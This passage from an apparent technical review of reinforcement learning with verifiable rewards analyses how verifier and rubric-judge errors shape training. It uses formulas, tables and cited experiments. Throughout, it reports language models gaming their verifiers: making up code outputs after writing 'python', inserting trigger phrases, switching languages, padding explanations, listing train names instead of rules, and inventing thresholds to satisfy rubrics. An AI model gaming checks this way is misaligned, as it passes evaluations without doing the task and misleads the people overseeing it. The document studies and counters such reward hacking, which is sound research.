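| Dropping random criteria at each step | Mainly shortcuts that exploit a fixed reward | Yes |
| Early stopping | Damage from judge errors late in training | Only in hindsight |
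| Negative criteria | Misspecification | Only in part |
| Revised rubrics | Misspecification and unclear wording | Yes, with mixed results |
| Grouped criteria or one overall score | Misspecification in how verdicts combine | Yes, with partial recovery |

The clearest evidence is for using a stronger judge. It reduces judge errors, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs it cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, as rated by GPT-5.4. A stronger judge may still be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained with judges that reasoned before deciding also fooled the stronger model used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

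A second judge can also help without supplying the reward. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), GPT-4o-mini still supplies the reward, but another model reduces the influence of rewards that look unreliable. The score given by an independent judge rose from 0.271 with ordinary GRPO to 0.317. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the independent judge rejected fell only from 24.6% to 22.0%, so most of the errors remained.

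*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single shortcut would always raise the reward. When all the criteria were kept, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% on medical questions and later averaged 28.2%. Removing half the criteria raised the later average to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak in medicine barely changed, at 31.5%, so the method mainly limits the decline when a policy trains for too long. A developer who can run occasional checks with a stronger judge could get much of the same benefit by stopping near the peak. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the later average in medicine to 27.0%.

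Early stopping works poorly when answer quality drops early in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the general medical criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Stopping at step 50 would have avoided less than half of the eventual loss.

Negative criteria most directly address rubrics that reward only inclusion, but they have the least evidence behind them. Mahmoud and colleagues leave them for future work, and Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, removing the failure clauses lowered the score from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given how much the three runs varied. A penalty may need to cancel credit instead of subtracting a few points that the policy can earn back. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, describes such a veto.

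Revising the rubric can reduce the need to foresee its faults, because the policy's own answers reveal them. *CARE* (2026) compares the highest-scoring answer with a trusted one and adds a criterion for the most important difference. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins. Fan and Yoon's results, like those for EvoRS, suggest that the timing matters. A new policy trained from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric scored 9.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 13.0 when the rubric was revised during training and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric.

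More specific criteria can also make a rubric easier to exploit, because they identify which claim the policy has to invent. A policy can satisfy "state the threshold", for example, by making up a threshold. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on tasks that have no honest complete answer. Seven of eleven methods produced rubrics that rewarded dishonest answers at least as often as a crude general rubric asking for decisive, well-cited answers.

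## How reward errors change what a model learns

Rule-based verifiers, verifier models, rubric judges and stored reference answers all produce some wrong rewards. The harm depends partly on how often this happens, but more on whether the policy can learn to write the kind of answer that the verifier scores incorrectly.

### The gap between right and wrong answers

Suppose a verifier rewards wrong answers at rate *a* and refuses the reward to right answers at rate *b*. With rewards of 1 and 0, right answers earn 1 − *b* on average and wrong answers earn *a*. The gap between them is

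$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.30, right answers earn 0.70 on average, wrong answers earn 0.10, and *J* is 0.60. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts answers by coin toss has a *J* of 0. If *J* is negative, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves only the gap between right and wrong answers, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a right answer's advantage therefore exceeds a wrong answer's by *J*/σ on average, where σ is √(*q*(1 − *q*)) and *q* is the share of all answers that earn the reward. If a quarter of the policy's answers are right, the verifier in the example rewards 25% of all answers (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10). That makes σ 0.433 and the difference in advantage 1.39. A perfect verifier would also reward 25%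 of the answers, but the difference would be 2.31, so the errors weaken the push towards right answers by 40%.

Rad and colleagues derive three predictions. If *J* is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and reward errors affect only how long this takes. If *J* is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If *J* is negative, the policy learns to answer wrongly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programming problems with random errors in the rewards, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*.

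The claim that errors only slow learning assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, though many developers apply one. Gupta and Joshi note that with this penalty the policy settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on *J*. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that wrong rewards lead to a strictly worse final policy. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two small Qwen models trained on grade-school problems with planted errors, and sampling many more answers per question did not recover the lost accuracy. A positive *J* is therefore a reason to expect improvement, but not to expect the same final accuracy as with clean rewards.

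A model can also learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same *J*, because σ depends on which errors the verifiers make. The table gives the difference in advantage for two verifiers whose *J* is 0.3.

| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Mostly false negatives (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.6) | Mostly false positives (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 0.85 |

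False positives slow learning more than false negatives do when the policy is usually wrong, and less when it is usually right. This may explain two results that seem to conflict. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, where the policy trained with clean rewards scored only 20.8, the score at a *J* of 0.3 was 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that false negatives did more damage on the easier grade-school problems.

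### Error figures that do not fit the formula

The rate *a* is a share of wrong answers and *b* is a share of right ones, but published error figures often have a different denominator. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science runs, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of all its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%, which add up to the 24.2% on which the judge and the panel disagreed. Using these figures as *a* and *b* gives a *J* of 0.76. The real value is lower and depends on how many criteria the answers actually met.

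| Criteria truly met | *a* | *b* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.198 / 0.70 = 0.28 | 0.044 / 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.198 / 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.044 / 0.60 = 0.07 | 0.43 |

Other papers report errors as a share of acceptances or of rejections, which can mislead even more. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language model that checks its own answers to olympiad problems. Nearly everything it rejected was wrong, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, so *a* was about 0.9 and *J* could not exceed 0.13.

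### Random errors

The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, which is true only if errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on some other property of the question or the answer. The policy may be unable to cause it, as when a program has stored the wrong answer to one question. Or the policy may learn to trigger it, as when a judge accepts any legal opinion that contains the phrase "on balance". In that case, *a* rises during training and *J* falls.

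Policies can tolerate many random errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. They swapped the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Without swaps, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions swapped, which makes *J* 0.2, accuracy still peaked at 72.02%. With 50% swapped, *J* is zero and training failed, as the formula predicts.

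Another of their experiments makes this tolerance less impressive. They rewarded the policy for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and accuracy peaked at 70.21%. Most of the improvement on this test therefore did not need correct rewards. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason before RLVR, which mainly brought this ability out. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, collapsed when Lv and colleagues swapped the rewards on 30% of questions, although a *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

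The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Lv and colleagues argue that errors in individual answers are nearly harmless, so they swapped the rewards for whole questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming study that found the reverse. Flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO may explain this because it gives rare rewards the largest advantages, even when those rewards are wrong.

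Lv and colleagues also ran one of the few such tests outside mathematics and code. They trained policies on open-ended requests using reward models of different accuracy, then had GPT-4o compare the policies' outputs on 200 requests. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net lead of only 4% over the one trained at 75%, but a large lead over the one trained at 65%.

### Wrong reference answers

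A wrong reference answer gives the same wrong reward every time the question appears, so its effects do not average out. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this using a model's own mistakes as reference answers. They started with a set of supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had trained on this set and found little harm, but 16.4% of its answers were right. Zhu and Kang removed those and used the remaining 12,769 as reference answers to train the same model with GRPO.

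The resulting policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct references. It did about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over five tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were. With half the references wrong, the MATH-500 score was more than 3 points lower.

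Wrong references of this kind are easy to learn. The policy received 149% more reward from them than from correct ones, because it already tended to give those answers. With several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training. Its accuracy on a single attempt improved, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the decline.

The formula fails in this case. If every reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, *b* is 1 and *J* is negative, so accuracy should fall towards zero. It did not, perhaps because the policy also learned to format its answers correctly. An average error rate is a poor predictor when the errors are tied to particular questions.

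Human mistakes have similar effects. In a sample of 600 database questions, 62% had faulty reference answers, which Zhu and Kang corrected. Training on the original data instead of the corrected data lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters.

Language models often write the reference answers in legal and commonsense data. If the model that writes them makes the same mistakes as the policy, training reinforces those mistakes, as it does when a majority vote is wrong.

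Some errors outside the policy's control do less damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which incomplete tests accepted some faulty programs. The reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

To see what happens when a policy can cause reward errors, Egashira and colleagues added faults to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. Both models began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier.

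| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50% | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Refuses right answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower improvement |
| Refuses right answers written in English | Much slower improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Stalls below the normal level |
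| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

False negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policies learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that caused language-detection errors. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

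False positives did lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with false positives for "Certainly" and 0.6% with false positives for "python". The effects differed so much because policies that learned to write "Certainly!" still went on to do the sum properly, while those that learned to write "python" produced a piece of code and then made up its output.

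At the start, ordinary reasoning earned the reward about one time in five, while an answer containing "python" earned it every time. Training therefore moved the policy towards writing code, even though the model made up the results. Once every answer contained code, every answer earned the reward, so all the advantages were zero and training had no signal to reverse the collapse.

Egashira and colleagues measure whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers by its conditional advantage:

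$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage an answer would have under a perfect verifier. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, these advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, and a phrase that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has −0.33.

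They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive advantage led to a stall. Rare phrases with a negative advantage usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them, while rare phrases with a positive advantage spread along with the right answers.

None of this is visible in the error rate before training. If 5% of wrong answers contain the trigger when training starts, *a* is 0.05 and *J* is 0.95. Once the policy uses the trigger every time, *a* is 1 and *J* is 0. In one comparison, the verifier with fewer initial errors led to worse results. It accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, while the other verifier accepted them on both sides, a range twice as wide. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided verifier taught the policy to estimate consistently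 too high or too low.

Their task is simple and their faults are artificial, but the same description fits other results. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed, about 94% of its replies became the words "Thought Process:". The description also fits the planted biases that policies exploited in rubric training.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A verifier that checks only the conclusion also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and GRPO reinforces both. A policy that says "yes, because every advertisement is an offer" gets the one-dollar coat right, but it will get the next advertisement wrong if the shop has not limited the number of buyers. In chemistry, a policy might correctly answer "ethanal" on the false assumption that oxidising ethanol always stops there, and then fail on a question about full oxidation, which gives ethanoic acid.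 Rewarding bad reasoning matters most in law and science, where people rely on the reasons as much as on the answer and apply them to new cases.

Checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning in mathematics too, though a long calculation seldom reaches the right number by accident. *Cliff* (2026) compares a program that checks final answers with teacher models that also read the reasoning. The program and the teachers agreed on 85% to 90% of responses. The disagreements included answers that the program accepted but a teacher judged badly reasoned. Some of those judgements were probably wrong, since one of the teachers was less reliable.

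Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a clearer case in logic puzzles. The model reads descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and must find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A correct rule can be worded in many ways, so the verifier checks only whether the rule sorts the listed trains correctly. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east") without giving a general rule.

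On the 250 hardest puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano passed in this way 184 times and found a real rule in 3% of cases. The larger GPT-5 did so on 4 of 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-mini never did so at its lowest reasoning effort, but did more than 80 times at its highest. Some of these answers were harder to spot because they looked like rules but named every car individually.

Helff and colleagues detect the trick by renaming the trains and testing the same answer again. A list of train names fails after this change, while a rule about red cars still works. They attribute the behaviour to RLVR because none of the models trained without it used the trick. That comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5 and two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR did not use the trick either.

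Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the model's reward and its score on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, almost no gap appeared.

### What happens when a program can score the reasons

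Arunkumar and colleagues went further and scored the reasons. They used computer access rules, which allow or block an action according to ten facts, such as who is asking and where the data will go. There are 124,416 combinations of these facts, so a program can work out exactly which facts settle each decision. The model states a decision and explains it. The true score is high if the explanation cites all the facts that matter and no others.

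A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 150 steps with the exact score, and then with seven verifiers that each had one fault. The selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The true score before training was 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
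|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that the answer cites the relevant facts, but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Cannot tell some related facts apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
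| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked only the decision gave a correct decision the same reward whether the reasons were good or bad. Its reward soon stopped being useful for training, because the policy's decisions were nearly always right. On 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers earned the reward, so those steps gave no signal.

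The next two verifiers in the table led the policy to pad its explanations. In one case, the policy cited eight facts when only three mattered. The verifier gave a high reward because the eight facts were enough to settle the decision, but the list's F₁ score is only 6/11, or 0.55. A legal rubric that credits every relevant fact and deducts nothing for irrelevant ones encourages the same behaviour.

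Some faulty verifiers did no harm. One lacked an access rule and, by the end of training, scored explanations more than 0.3 too low. It still ranked them almost correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking. The language model used as a verifier also ranked explanations well, though Arunkumar and colleagues tried it in only one run.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a developer can predict the damage from the selection error before training. This seems to contradict Egashira and colleagues, who found that initial error rates predict little. The difference probably comes from the test answers. Arunkumar and colleagues deliberately wrote padded explanations for their test, while error rates measured on a policy's early answers miss any trick the policy has not yet learned.

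The size of the effect is uncertain. In ten further runs with different software and models, rewards from the verifier that checked for sufficient facts always lowered the true score relative to exact rewards, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. No program can list every sufficient reason in legal reasoning, but a developer could adapt the method by having lawyers rank pairs of opinions, some deliberately padded, and checking how often the verifier prefers the one the lawyers ranked lower.

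### Correcting the reward

If errors are random and the developer knows both rates, a simple adjustment removes their average effect. A right answer earns *a* + *J* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the corrected reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{J}$$

With *a* = 0.10 and *J* = 0.60, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.17. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, or 0. The correction makes rewards vary more, because dividing by a small *J* magnifies every chance error. GRPO removes any shift and scale common to the group, which would cancel the correction, so Gupta and Joshi note that developers have to apply it after GRPO has rescaled the rewards.

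Developers can estimate *b* by checking a sample of rejections. Suppose a rule-based verifier accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. Experts check 60 of the rejected answers and find 12 right, which suggests that about 120 of the 600 are right. If all the accepted answers are right, *b* is 120 / (400 + 120), or 0.23. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of rejections to a small verifier model throughout training and corrects for false negatives alone. With planted formatting errors, it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, such corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Checking rejections doesn't detect false positives, so a developer who worries about those must sample accepted answers as well.

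These corrections cannot repair wrong references. Zhu and Kang tried one on data with 50% wrong references and found no consistent improvement, even though they supplied the true error rates, which a developer would not normally know. The correction uses an average error rate, which fits none of the questions because the verifier is always right about half of them and always wrong about the rest. No one has tested the corrections against errors that the policy can trigger.

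Auditing the reference answers works, but it takes effort. For the database questions, one researcher corrected each answer, a second checked the correction, and a third settled any disagreement. For mathematics, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every acceptable answer to each problem, then checked samples by hand. A developer working on legal questions could save time by sending lawyers only those where a strong model disagrees with the reference answer, though this would miss mistakes the model also makes.

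Occasionally using a perfect verifier can limit reward errors that the policy triggers. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, policies that would have stalled reached nearly normal accuracy. Preventing collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Measuring errors during training

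A verifier's error rates can change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Measuring *a* and *b* on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training would reveal this change. Gupta and Joshi also advise tracking a trusted score alongside the reward.

Estimating *J* requires checking a manageable number of answers. If experts mark 200 right and 200 wrong answers and find that *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.30, the 95% interval for *J* runs from about 0.52 to 0.68, which is precise enough to detect a serious decline between two checkpoints.

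Developers who work on law or commonsense have particular reason to take these measurements because they cannot rely on published results. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Some Qwen models may also have seen the tests before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards raised that Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while other model families improved little or got worse. A policy will probably also exploit errors it can trigger in the grading of legal answers, since this follows from how training works. But the amount of random error it can tolerate may be different there, because that seems to depend on how much the model already knows about the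 subject.

Experts should also read the wrongly accepted answers instead of only counting them. Unrelated mistakes are probably random, but if several answers share a phrase or a habit, such as listing every fact in the case, training may amplify it.
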